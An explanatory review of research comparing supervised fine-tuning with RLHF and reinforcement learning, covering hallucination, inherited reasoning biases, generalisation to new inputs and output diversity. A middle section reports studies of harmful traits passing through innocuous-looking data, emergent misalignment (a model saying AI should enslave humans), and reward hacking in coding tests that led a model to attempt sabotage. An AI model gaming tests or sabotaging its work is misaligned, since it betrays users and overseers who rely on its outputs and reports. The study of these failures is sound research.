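These results fit Schulman and Goldberg's prediction that a model would learn to guess when it lacks an answer. But the largest drop was on questions whose answers the model had known, so the results may have another cause. Gekhman and colleagues still favour the view that the model learned a habit of giving ungrounded answers, because it also got worse at types of question absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make a model worse at saying who founded a company.

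Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same kind of damage in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, so it was not limited to PaLM 2. Accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

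They then compared invented facts about entities with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a made-up city in Greece, with invented facts about random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The realistic names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts, while a million facts about random identifiers caused almost none. After learning about Bergadena, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. If models were simply learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds of fact should have done similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly disrupt stored facts with similar internal representations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that the answers to newly learned facts become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

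Self-distillation, which penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, reduced the drop from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned the new facts. The method resembles the KL penalty in RLHF. On Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions with model-written answers, the drop from the peak was 7.4 points with standard SFT and 1.7 with self-distillation.

This is good evidence that forgetting explains much of the damage to known facts. It does not refute the claim about guessing, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only mistakes on questions the model had answered correctly before. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples* found that when a question is outside a model's knowledge, its wrong answers tend to resemble the answers given to unfamiliar examples in training. If those training answers are "I don't know", the model tends to give that answer too. SFT therefore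 seems to teach models what to do when they don't know an answer, as Schulman and Goldberg argued.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied the idea to chat data. They split 3,468 written answers into claims, tested whether the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could recall each one, and rewrote the answers to leave out the claims it could not recall. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people.

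| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own answers to factual prompts | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Rewritten to fit its knowledge | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Going by the percentages, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but the model also refused half of the requests and gave half as many supported facts. Becker and colleagues describe this as a more cautious way of answering, and do not claim that the model became better at recalling facts. In the second row, training on unchecked on-policy data did not improve accuracy, because a model's own answers contain its mistakes.

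### Human-like reasoning biases

Written answers might also pass on the ways people reason. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested language models for three well-known human biases before and after fine-tuning.

In the certainty effect, many people prefer a certain \$3,000 to an 80% chance of \$4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of \$4,000 to a 25% chance of \$3,000. Each choice is reasonable alone, but the two are inconsistent because the second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent; so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, but people accept it more readily than the same argument with made-up words. In the decoy effect, adding an option that nobody should choose makes a similar but better option more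 popular.

Itzhak and colleagues gave each model a version of the question that should trigger the bias and a neutral version. The bias score is the share of responses in which the model made the expected choice in the first version, minus that share in the second. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum. The two belief columns cover valid arguments with believable conclusions and invalid arguments with unbelievable ones.

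| Model | Training | Certainty | Belief (valid) | Belief (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci | pretraining only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 | instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 | instruction tuning and RLHF | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | pretraining only | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | pretraining only | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
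| Mistral 7B Instruct | instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Instruction tuning is SFT on a broad mix of tasks phrased as instructions. All these scores were higher after instruction tuning, and the model with RLHF scored highest in its family. Results for the decoy effect were mixed. OpenAI has not published exactly how its two fine-tuned models differ, so the increase between them may not be due to RLHF alone.

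A bias score near zero also does not prove that a model reasons well, because a model that ignores the question will give the same answer to both versions. The original GPT-3, for example, almost always chose the last option in the decoy tests. Its successors became more accurate on the logic problems as they became more biased, so some of the increase in bias may have occurred only because fine-tuning made the models respond to the content of the question.

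If the biases came from the fine-tuning answers, models fine-tuned on the same answers should have similar biases. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by fine-tuning two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 biases in every model and checked which models had similar patterns.

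Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more in their biases than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. Some biases also kept their direction when the instruction data was swapped. Most models built on OLMo avoided the option with a guaranteed outcome, while most built on T5 preferred it.

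The two studies are compatible. OLMo and T5 showed little bias before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seems to bring these biases out, while pretraining largely determines which ones appear. But 0.104 still indicates weak grouping, and the main experiment had only two pretrained models, which also differ in architecture. The experiment is evidence against blaming the writers of the instruction data for most of these biases. It is less informative about habits such as tone and length, which Gudibande and colleagues could trace directly to the training answers.

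### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Answers written by one model can pass on its traits to a model trained on them, even when the answers seem unrelated to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed outputs that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned model chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

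In a more worrying version, the teacher had learned to give harmful answers. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to some ordinary questions.

The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the lists carry no hidden message about owls that any reader could learn. The explanation depends on shared initialisation, meaning that both models start from the same weights $\theta_0$. Suppose that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. On any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

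$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, and the argument no longer applies. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, though real fine-tuning takes many steps and uses sampled text instead of the teacher's exact outputs.

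Human labellers share no weights with the model, so their biases can't spread this way. The risk arises when developers train a model on answers from a related model, and filtering those answers for bad content may not be enough. The result also counts against the view that SFT only memorises. None of the training examples mentioned an animal, so the student could not have got "owl" from memorised examples.

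### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) report an even broader change. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. One such answer was that AI should enslave humans.

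Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user unsafe code, and to have applied it elsewhere. SFT clearly generalised here, though not in a way any developer would want. A model that had only memorised the examples would have written insecure code in similar situations and answered other questions as before.

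Reinforcement learning can also produce emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found it in reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad answers. The paper also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic taught a model ways to cheat the tests used in coding tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage.

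Neither experiment drew its harmful reward from human preferences, so they do not show that RLHF causes emergent misalignment. The Anthropic researchers tried RLHF as a remedy. With ordinary chat prompts, it made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the model remained misaligned when working as an agent on longer tasks. More varied RLHF prompts worked better, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The second result parallels the finding that training on insecure code was harmless when users had asked for such code.

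## What was found when RLHF and SFT were compared on new inputs

Anthropic's attempt to repair its misaligned model shows that what a model learns from RLHF doesn't always carry over to new kinds of input. The main controlled test of whether it carries over better than what a model learns from SFT is still the one Kirk and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. Kirk and colleagues used LLaMA 7B and the OPT family, which are small and old by current standards. But they trained them with RLHF proper, whereas much of the later evidence cited to show that RLHF generalizes better than SFT comes from RLVR.

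### The design of the comparison

For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a reward model on about 64,000 human choices between two summaries, then used PPO to train the SFT model using the reward model's scores. They chose the learning rates using only Reddit posts, since a developer would not normally have the new inputs in advance. They then tested the models on other Reddit posts and, as the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, on news articles.

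The instruction-following experiments used existing models from AlpacaFarm, a project for studying methods that learn from human feedback. These models also started from LLaMA 7B. The answers used for SFT came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and people supplied the comparisons for the reward model. The in-distribution test used new instructions generated in the same way as the training set. One out-of-distribution test, AlpacaEval, combines instructions from several public datasets. The other, Sequential Instructions, contains tasks with several linked steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and explaining why each belongs there.

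GPT-4 received each input with the model's answer and a reference answer, and chose the better answer. A model's score is the percentage of these comparisons it won. People wrote the reference summaries, and text-davinci-003 wrote the reference answers to the instructions.

The study also included best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This method uses the human comparisons but leaves the SFT model's weights unchanged. If it does as well as RLHF on new inputs, any advantage RLHF has over SFT there comes from the reward model rather than from reinforcement learning.

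### Absolute performance and the generalisation gap

RLHF and best-of-16 both had higher win rates than SFT on every test, with familiar and new inputs. Best-of-16 did better than RLHF on both summarisation tests and worse on all three instruction tests. The reward model could therefore account for all of RLHF's advantage over SFT in summarisation. Reinforcement learning may have added to the advantage on instructions, but Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why the ranking differed between the two tasks.

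A method that scores higher on new inputs may score higher on familiar ones too, so the higher score alone does not show that it generalises better. The invented win rates below are for one SFT model and three possible RLHF models.

| | Familiar inputs | New inputs | Generalisation gap | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 67% |
| RLHF, case A | 45% | 35% | 10 points | 78% |
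| RLHF, case B | 45% | 30% | 15 points | 67% |
| RLHF, case C | 45% | 43% | 2 points | 96% |

RLHF produced better quality than SFT on the new inputs in all three cases, but it clearly made the model less sensitive to a change of inputs only in case C. In case A, the two methods had equal losses when measured in points, but RLHF lost a smaller share of its original score.

Kirk and colleagues measured, in points, the gap between each method's performance on familiar inputs and on new ones. The gap was similar for all three methods on summarisation and AlpacaEval. RLHF had a clearly smaller gap than SFT only on Sequential Instructions, the hardest shift.

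They also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers directly. RLHF and best-of-16 each had a win rate against SFT about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. A direct comparison can detect differences that a comparison with a third answer misses, so this is some evidence that RLHF generalises better on the easier shift too. But the effect is small, and best-of-16 showed it as well, so it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning was the cause. In the abstract, Kirk and colleagues conclude that RLHF generalises better than SFT, particularly as the shift grows. In the discussion, they more cautiously call the results mixed once they account for performance on familiar inputs, and describe RLHF as similar to SFT or slightly worse on the easier shifts.

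The reward model worked well on news too. It predicted 75.8% of human choices between Reddit summaries and 71.6% of those between news summaries, where people also agree with each other less often. Best-of-16 may have had the same gap as SFT because the reward model could only pick from summaries the SFT model wrote, and those were worse for news.

A second set of experiments used five OPT models, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Kirk and colleagues split the Reddit posts by length, by how positive the language was, and by whether they came from a forum about relationships. They trained the models on one part of each split and tested them on the other. At the largest size, best-of-N sampling again did better than RLHF, and RLHF did better than SFT. The gap between results on the two parts also shrank more clearly for RLHF than for SFT as the models grew. Another reward model, trained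 on the full set of comparisons, scored the outputs. That probably favours RLHF and best-of-N, which are both designed to get high scores from a very similar reward model.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 71.7% of stored comparisons between Reddit summaries and 65.5% of those between news summaries. People agree with each other at about the same rates. Kirk and colleagues also asked people to judge a small sample of the summaries from their own models:

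| Win rate against the reference | Reddit, RLHF | Reddit, SFT | News, RLHF | News, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's choices | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| Human choices | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

When GPT-4 judged, SFT's win rate fell 32 points from Reddit to news and RLHF's fell 16. When humans judged, RLHF's fell more, by 18 points compared with 10 for SFT. Each win rate comes from only 25 inputs, so GPT-4's 24% and 8% are six wins and two. The sample is far too small to overturn the main result, but the disagreement means that the evidence for RLHF's advantage on news comes almost entirely from an AI judge.

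The instruction tests put SFT at a disadvantage. Text-davinci-003 wrote both the SFT targets and the reference answers, so an SFT model that imitated its targets perfectly would win only about half of the comparisons, while an RLHF model could win more. These tests also involve SFT on another model's answers rather than on answers written by people.

RLHF models also tend to write longer answers. If GPT-4 rates answers higher for being longer, some of RLHF's advantage could come from length, perhaps most of all on Sequential Instructions, where a short answer can easily skip a step.

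Like most such experiments, the study compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RLHF. The RLHF training used tens of thousands of human comparisons that SFT alone did not, so the study doesn't show which method makes better use of the same amount of human work.

The benefit may also depend on model size. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters with a reward model of fixed size, and the larger models gained less from RLHF. Their reward model learned from correctness labels on mathematics and code as well as from human preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about RLHF on open-ended tasks. Still, it suggests that results from a 7-billion-parameter model may not hold for much larger ones.

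### Later comparisons on shifted inputs

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) is the closest follow-up. It repeated the shift from Reddit to news with two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. GPT-5-nano judged each summary against one written by a person. One of the RLHF methods was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. GRPO is best known from RLVR, but here the scores came from a reward model trained on human comparisons. The table shows win rates for models trained only on Reddit data.

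| | Reddit | News | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 points |
| Llama, SFT then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 points |
| OLMo, SFT | 43.1% | 39.0% | 4.1 points |
| OLMo, SFT then GRPO | 51.1% | 42.8% | 8.3 points |

RLHF improved both models on news, which agrees with Kirk and colleagues' findings. But it nearly closed Llama's gap and doubled OLMo's, so how well the same method on the same data appears to generalise can depend on the base model.

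RLHF did not do better than SFT on every task. Karouzos and colleagues also trained models on answers to engineering questions from Reddit and tested them on cooking questions. OLMo won 64% of comparisons after SFT alone and 58% after RLHF, with either PPO or GRPO. The cooking questions differ only mildly from the engineering questions, since both come from the same site and have the same format.

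Training data often mattered more than the training method. Adding news articles to the Reddit posts in the SFT data raised Llama's win rate on news after SFT alone from 36.1% to 57.3%, almost as high as GRPO had achieved without the news articles. The highest score, 83.4%, also came from SFT on news summaries written by a larger model. Language-model judges may favour text written by language models, so that figure could be inflated. Training on these summaries also made the models' answers much less varied.

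*Metis-SPECS* (2025) compared SFT with DPO, a form of preference training without reinforcement learning, on equal amounts of data, using a model that handles images as well as text. SFT learned the training task faster, but DPO did better when the test required a different answer format, and its advantage grew as training continued. A combination of the two losses generalised best. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so sampling from the model during training can't explain DPO's advantage over SFT. However, each DPO example also contained a rejected answer, so the comparison was not quite equal.

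### Less varied answers

RLHF scored better than SFT, but its summaries were less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the 16 differed (per-input diversity). They also took one summary from each post and measured how much these differed from each other (across-input diversity). They measured the differences by counting distinct word sequences, comparing meanings using numerical representations of the text, and checking how often sentences contradict or entail each other.

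Per-input diversity was much lower for RLHF than for SFT on the first two measures. The largest OPT model scored 0.07 after RLHF and 0.79 after SFT for distinct word sequences, and 0.06 and 0.45 for differences in meaning. If asked to summarize the same post again, the RLHF model would have produced almost the same summary. Across different posts, the two methods were much closer. LLAMA's RLHF summaries were only slightly less varied than its SFT summaries. Best-of-16 showed no such drop on these measures, so the reward model alone does not explain the drop. For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

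*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the RLHF objective itself favours this narrowing, because maximising reward concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose the SFT model gives two answers equal probability and one scores 0.2 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would choose the higher-scoring answer about 55% of the time. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Kirk and colleagues used, this is $e^4$, or about 55, so the policy would give that answer 98% of the time even though labellers only slightly preferred it.

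With $\beta = 1$ the same policy would give the answer only 55% of the time, so a stronger KL penalty should preserve diversity. But when Kirk and colleagues tested values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1, stronger penalties generally lowered the win rate, as expected, and also made the 16 summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues don't explain why. Since a very strong penalty should leave the policy close to the SFT model, the result probably reflects how PPO behaved in practice rather than the optimum of the objective.

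Results from other kinds of reinforcement learning are closer to the theory. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows mathematically that the penalty preserves diversity when the starting model is capable, but somewhat lowers training accuracy. In experiments, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that a strong penalty kept solutions varied on one task without lowering the success rate, but greatly reduced correctness on a mathematical one. Kirk and colleagues' finding is therefore best read as applying to one summarisation set-up.

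SFT can also sharply reduce the diversity of a model's outputs. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through SFT, DPO and RLVR. They measured how much outputs differed in meaning on 15 tasks, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity. The reasoning version, whose SFT answers came from two other models, lost 62% during SFT and only 4% more during DPO. The instruction version, which learned from a wider range of sources, lost 38% during SFT and another 23% during DPO. After RLVR, the two versions retained similar amounts, 38% and 34%.

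The source of the SFT answers therefore seems to matter a great deal. Many Reddit users wrote the summaries in Kirk and colleagues' SFT data, which may be why their SFT model's output stayed so varied. An SFT model trained on the output of one or two other models might have differed much less from the RLHF model.

### Variety among good answers

A model that writes nonsense scores well on most measures of diversity. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore counted only answers of adequate quality. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they always returned the same results. Effective semantic diversity is then

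$$\frac{\text{number of different valid programs}}{\text{number of programs sampled}}$$

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models produced more duplicates among their valid programs than SFT models did, but wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced more distinct ones. Suppose an SFT model writes 10 valid programs out of 32, all different, while a preference-trained model writes 24 valid programs, 16 of them different. The preference-trained model repeats itself more, but 50% of its programs are valid and distinct, compared with 31% for the SFT model. Preference-trained models also scored higher on 100 creative-writing prompts, where a language model judged both quality and similarity.

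This doesn't fully answer the concern about RLHF. The comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning seems to rest on Tulu 3 models, whose reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards rather than preferences. DPO does learn from preferences, but its increase over SFT was statistically significant only in creative writing, not in programming. The quality threshold for programming was also low, since a program only had to run. RLHF's loss of variety matters little to someone who needs one good summary, but it could matter a lot to someone who wants many different story ideas or a range of views on a disputed question.

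### A theoretical bound for RLHF

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, approached generalisation mathematically. They asked how far a policy trained on $n$ prompts falls short of the best possible policy on all prompts. Let $J(\pi)$ be the RLHF objective for policy $\pi$, the average reward minus the KL penalty. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\hat\pi_n$ the one that training on $n$ prompts would ideally reach, then, with high probability,

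$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_n) = \tilde{O}\big(n^{-1/2}\big)$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ means the shortfall shrinks at least this fast, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of prompts therefore roughly halves the upper bound on the shortfall.

The proof relies on algorithmic stability, which means that replacing one of the $n$ training prompts and training again produces a policy that does almost as well as the old one on every possible prompt. A policy trained this way can't depend much on particular training prompts, so its performance in training is a good guide to its performance on new ones.

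To show that RLHF is stable in this sense, Li and colleagues assume that the reward is linear, a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer, $r(x, y) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(x, y)$. They also assume feature coverage, meaning that the features that vary in the training data account for those of any new prompt and answer, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. This assumption would fail if, for example, the reward depended on politeness in legal letters and no training prompt gave any information about it.

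The bound leaves out most of what Kirk and colleagues tested. It assumes that the policy trains on the true reward, with no reward model and no human error in the comparisons. It also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, so it does not cover a change from Reddit posts to news. There is no matching analysis of SFT. Bounds of order $n^{-1/2}$ are common in supervised learning too, so the rate alone is no reason to prefer RLHF.

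Practical training is also further from the ideal policy than the formula suggests. To guarantee the same rate with $n$ prompts, Li and colleagues need about $n^2$ training steps for basic gradient ascent and about $n^4$ for the stochastic version, which uses less computation per step. With 1,000 prompts, the basic version needs about a million steps and the stochastic version about a trillion. Their experiments are small simulations with 24 and 32 features, not tests on language models. They also warn that stability has a drawback, because a policy that reliably captures the patterns in its training data will reproduce any societal biases among them.

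## Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

The slogan that SFT memorises while RL generalises comes from experiments in which a program checks the answers. These experiments test RLVR, so they bear on RLHF only indirectly. Results that depend only on training with the model's own rollouts may also hold for RLHF, but those that depend on an accurate checker may not. "Memorise" here mostly means that a model keeps applying a learned rule after the rule has changed.

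### A card game and a city walk

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that handles text and images, on two tasks. In one, a card game, the model receives four cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, so a king, a queen, a 4 and an ace can give 10 + 10 + 4 × 1 = 24. In the test, these cards count as 11, 12 and 13, and the same formula gives 29. The prompt states the rule each time.

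In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets and chooses a move at each point. It learns to answer with compass directions such as "northeast" but is tested on relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task has a text version and an image version. For the image versions, Chu and colleagues also kept the rules the same but changed the images, switching from black card suits to red ones and from New York to cities around the world.

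Chu and colleagues first trained the model with SFT. From that checkpoint, they continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

| Change between training and test | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game with images, new card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
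| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game with images, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL raised all six scores and SFT lowered all six. This consistency is the best evidence for the slogan, but the size of the effect varies widely. In the card game with new values, the RL model still failed 85% of the time. In navigation with new directions, the scores measure accuracy on single steps, so small differences compound over a route. If errors were independent, a model that gets 91.8% of steps right would complete a ten-step route without a mistake about 42% of the time, compared with 12% for a model that gets 80.8% right.

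After each attempt, the RL model also received a written message from the checker about the result and could try again, with its earlier attempts in the prompt. Chu and colleagues varied the number of these rounds in the text card game while keeping total computation the same. Accuracy with the new card values rose by 5.99 points with ten rounds, 2.99 with five and 2.15 with three, but only 0.48 with one. Much of the improvement on the changed rule therefore depended on repeated feedback, which an ordinary chat model doesn't get.

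In the image version of the card game, SFT did worse than RL even under the original rule. Ten more runs with different settings did not fix this. As SFT continued, the model became worse at recognising the cards, while RL made it better. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT mainly trained the reasoning, which takes up many more tokens than the list of cards. A misread card adds little to the SFT loss compared with a long calculation, even though it makes the answer wrong. An outcome reward, by contrast, depends on the model reading the cards correctly.

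### What RL needed from SFT

When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning without SFT to the original model in the text card game, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer, so there was nothing to reward. They note that DeepSeek had succeeded without SFT using a different base model, so the need for SFT depends on whether the model can already follow instructions.

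Too much SFT was also a problem, because reinforcement learning from such a checkpoint could not restore performance under the new rule. The model kept using the old one. This makes sense because the reinforcement learning used only the training rule. Under that rule, a model that ignores the stated card values and always counts a king as 10 earns full reward, so the reward doesn't encourage it to use the values in the prompt again.

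RL's advantage in these tests therefore depended on a starting model that had learned the answer format but still responded to the rule. RL may have preserved that responsiveness more than created it.

### Varying the prompt

Lin and colleagues had found that SFT models kept playing by the old card values. If this happens because the models come to ignore the rule, varying the rule during training should help. The team tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

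For Sokoban, they replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" in each training example with four random words and defined each one in the prompt. For the card game, they used several sets of values for the face cards, including one where all three were worth 8 and another where they were worth 7, 8 and 9. The model could no longer succeed by learning one fixed translation.

They also tried adding worked reasoning to the answers, and combined the two changes. For the RL comparison, they ran GRPO after ten steps of SFT on the worked reasoning. The table shows success rates for Qwen. The last Sokoban column shows results for the hardest version, which has a larger grid and two boxes instead of one.

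| Training | Sokoban: original | Sokoban: directions as numbers | Sokoban: hardest | Cards: original | Cards: J, Q, K = 5 | Cards: J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
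| RL | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 80% |

Training on varied prompts almost completely solved the problem of renamed directions, with the same loss function and no rewards. It also raised success from 23% to 71% when face cards counted as 5. Lin and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, but this helped less than varying the prompts.

Varied prompts barely helped, however, with the rule change that Chu and colleagues had used. With face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, success was 7%, compared with 6% for ordinary SFT. The training games had never included numbers above 10, so the model had to follow a new rule and do arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers. Lin and colleagues class this test as a change in both instructions and difficulty. Worked reasoning raised success to 86%, and Llama's results were similar. The fixed prompt therefore explains only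 part of the original failure. The rest seems to come from training on bare answers, which show the model a correct formula but not the steps for finding it.

This makes the comparison between answer-only SFT and RL less informative about the two objectives. The RL model had learned to write out its reasoning before answering, and SFT on worked reasoning did better than RL on all six tests in the table. But RL did better in at least one other case, with five cards instead of four, where Llama succeeded 37% of the time after RL and 23% after SFT with both changes.

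Two features of the experiment favour SFT with worked reasoning. First, the SFT models learned from the output of an RL model. Lin and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each problem from a Qwen3-8B model trained with reinforcement learning on the same game, and discarded the wrong ones. Second, RL on Llama reached only 43% success in Sokoban even on the original puzzle, so some of SFT's lead there is due to an unsuccessful RL run.

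For each method, Lin and colleagues also chose the checkpoint with the highest average score across the tests, including those with changed rules. A developer who doesn't know in advance how inputs will change can't do this. Choosing checkpoints this way makes every method look better, especially those whose scores fluctuate during training.

Varying the prompt takes little work, but the developer must know in advance what to vary, as McCoy and colleagues did when they added counterexamples to MNLI. A developer training a model on Sokoban can guess that the names of the directions might change, but it's harder to guess which patterns in thousands of customer-service conversations will later stop holding.

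### Longer training on worked reasoning

Games with changed rules are a narrow test. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the more practical question of whether training a model on one subject improves it in others. According to the summary by Lin and colleagues, models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning also improved at other kinds of reasoning and at tasks that need little reasoning, while models trained with SFT often became worse at the latter.

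Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that such SFT runs had stopped too early. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning written by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only responses with the right final answer. After one epoch, the model had improved a lot at mathematics and a little at coding and science, but had become worse at following instructions, much as Huan and colleagues had found.

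Ren and colleagues then trained for eight epochs. Scores on several unrelated tests fell at first, then rose above the original model's. They call this pattern "dip and recovery". It also appeared with other model families and when the training data was about programming instead of mathematics.

During the dip, the models seem to have copied the length of the training examples without yet having learned to use the extra reasoning. Their responses became much longer early in training, when scores were lowest, and then shorter as scores improved. Early on, the models often explored one unproductive path after another. Later, their correct answers contained more checking of their own work and less aimless exploration.

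Lin and colleagues saw the opposite order in their games, where performance on changed instructions rose briefly and then collapsed. The starting models may explain part of the difference. Ren and colleagues used pretrained models without instruction tuning and measured what the models gained. Many other comparisons start with instruction-tuned models, which already have skills that SFT can damage. Long reasoning is also harder to learn than short answers, so one epoch may be enough for short answers but too little for long reasoning.

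### Repetition and overfitting

Training for eight epochs means more steps and more repetition. To separate the two, Ren and colleagues compared one pass through about 20,000 examples with eight passes through 2,500. Both runs had 640 training steps and processed the same number of examples in total. The table gives scores on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), a set of graduate-level science questions and a coding test. The run in the last row also had 640 steps, but its batches were eight times larger, so it processed about eight times as many examples in total.

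| Training | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 examples, one pass | 48.0% | 46.8% | 45.4% |
| 2,500 examples, eight passes | 61.7% | 59.9% | 51.7% |
| 20,000 examples, eight passes, larger batches | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |

Repetition helped a great deal, including in subjects absent from the training data. The model trained repeatedly on only 2,500 examples scored 13 points higher in science, one of those subjects, than the model trained in a single pass. We would have expected it to score lower on new subjects if repetition mainly caused it to store its examples. The single pass gave a better result on one of the nine tests, which measures how well models avoid or detect false statements (75.2% against 72.6%).

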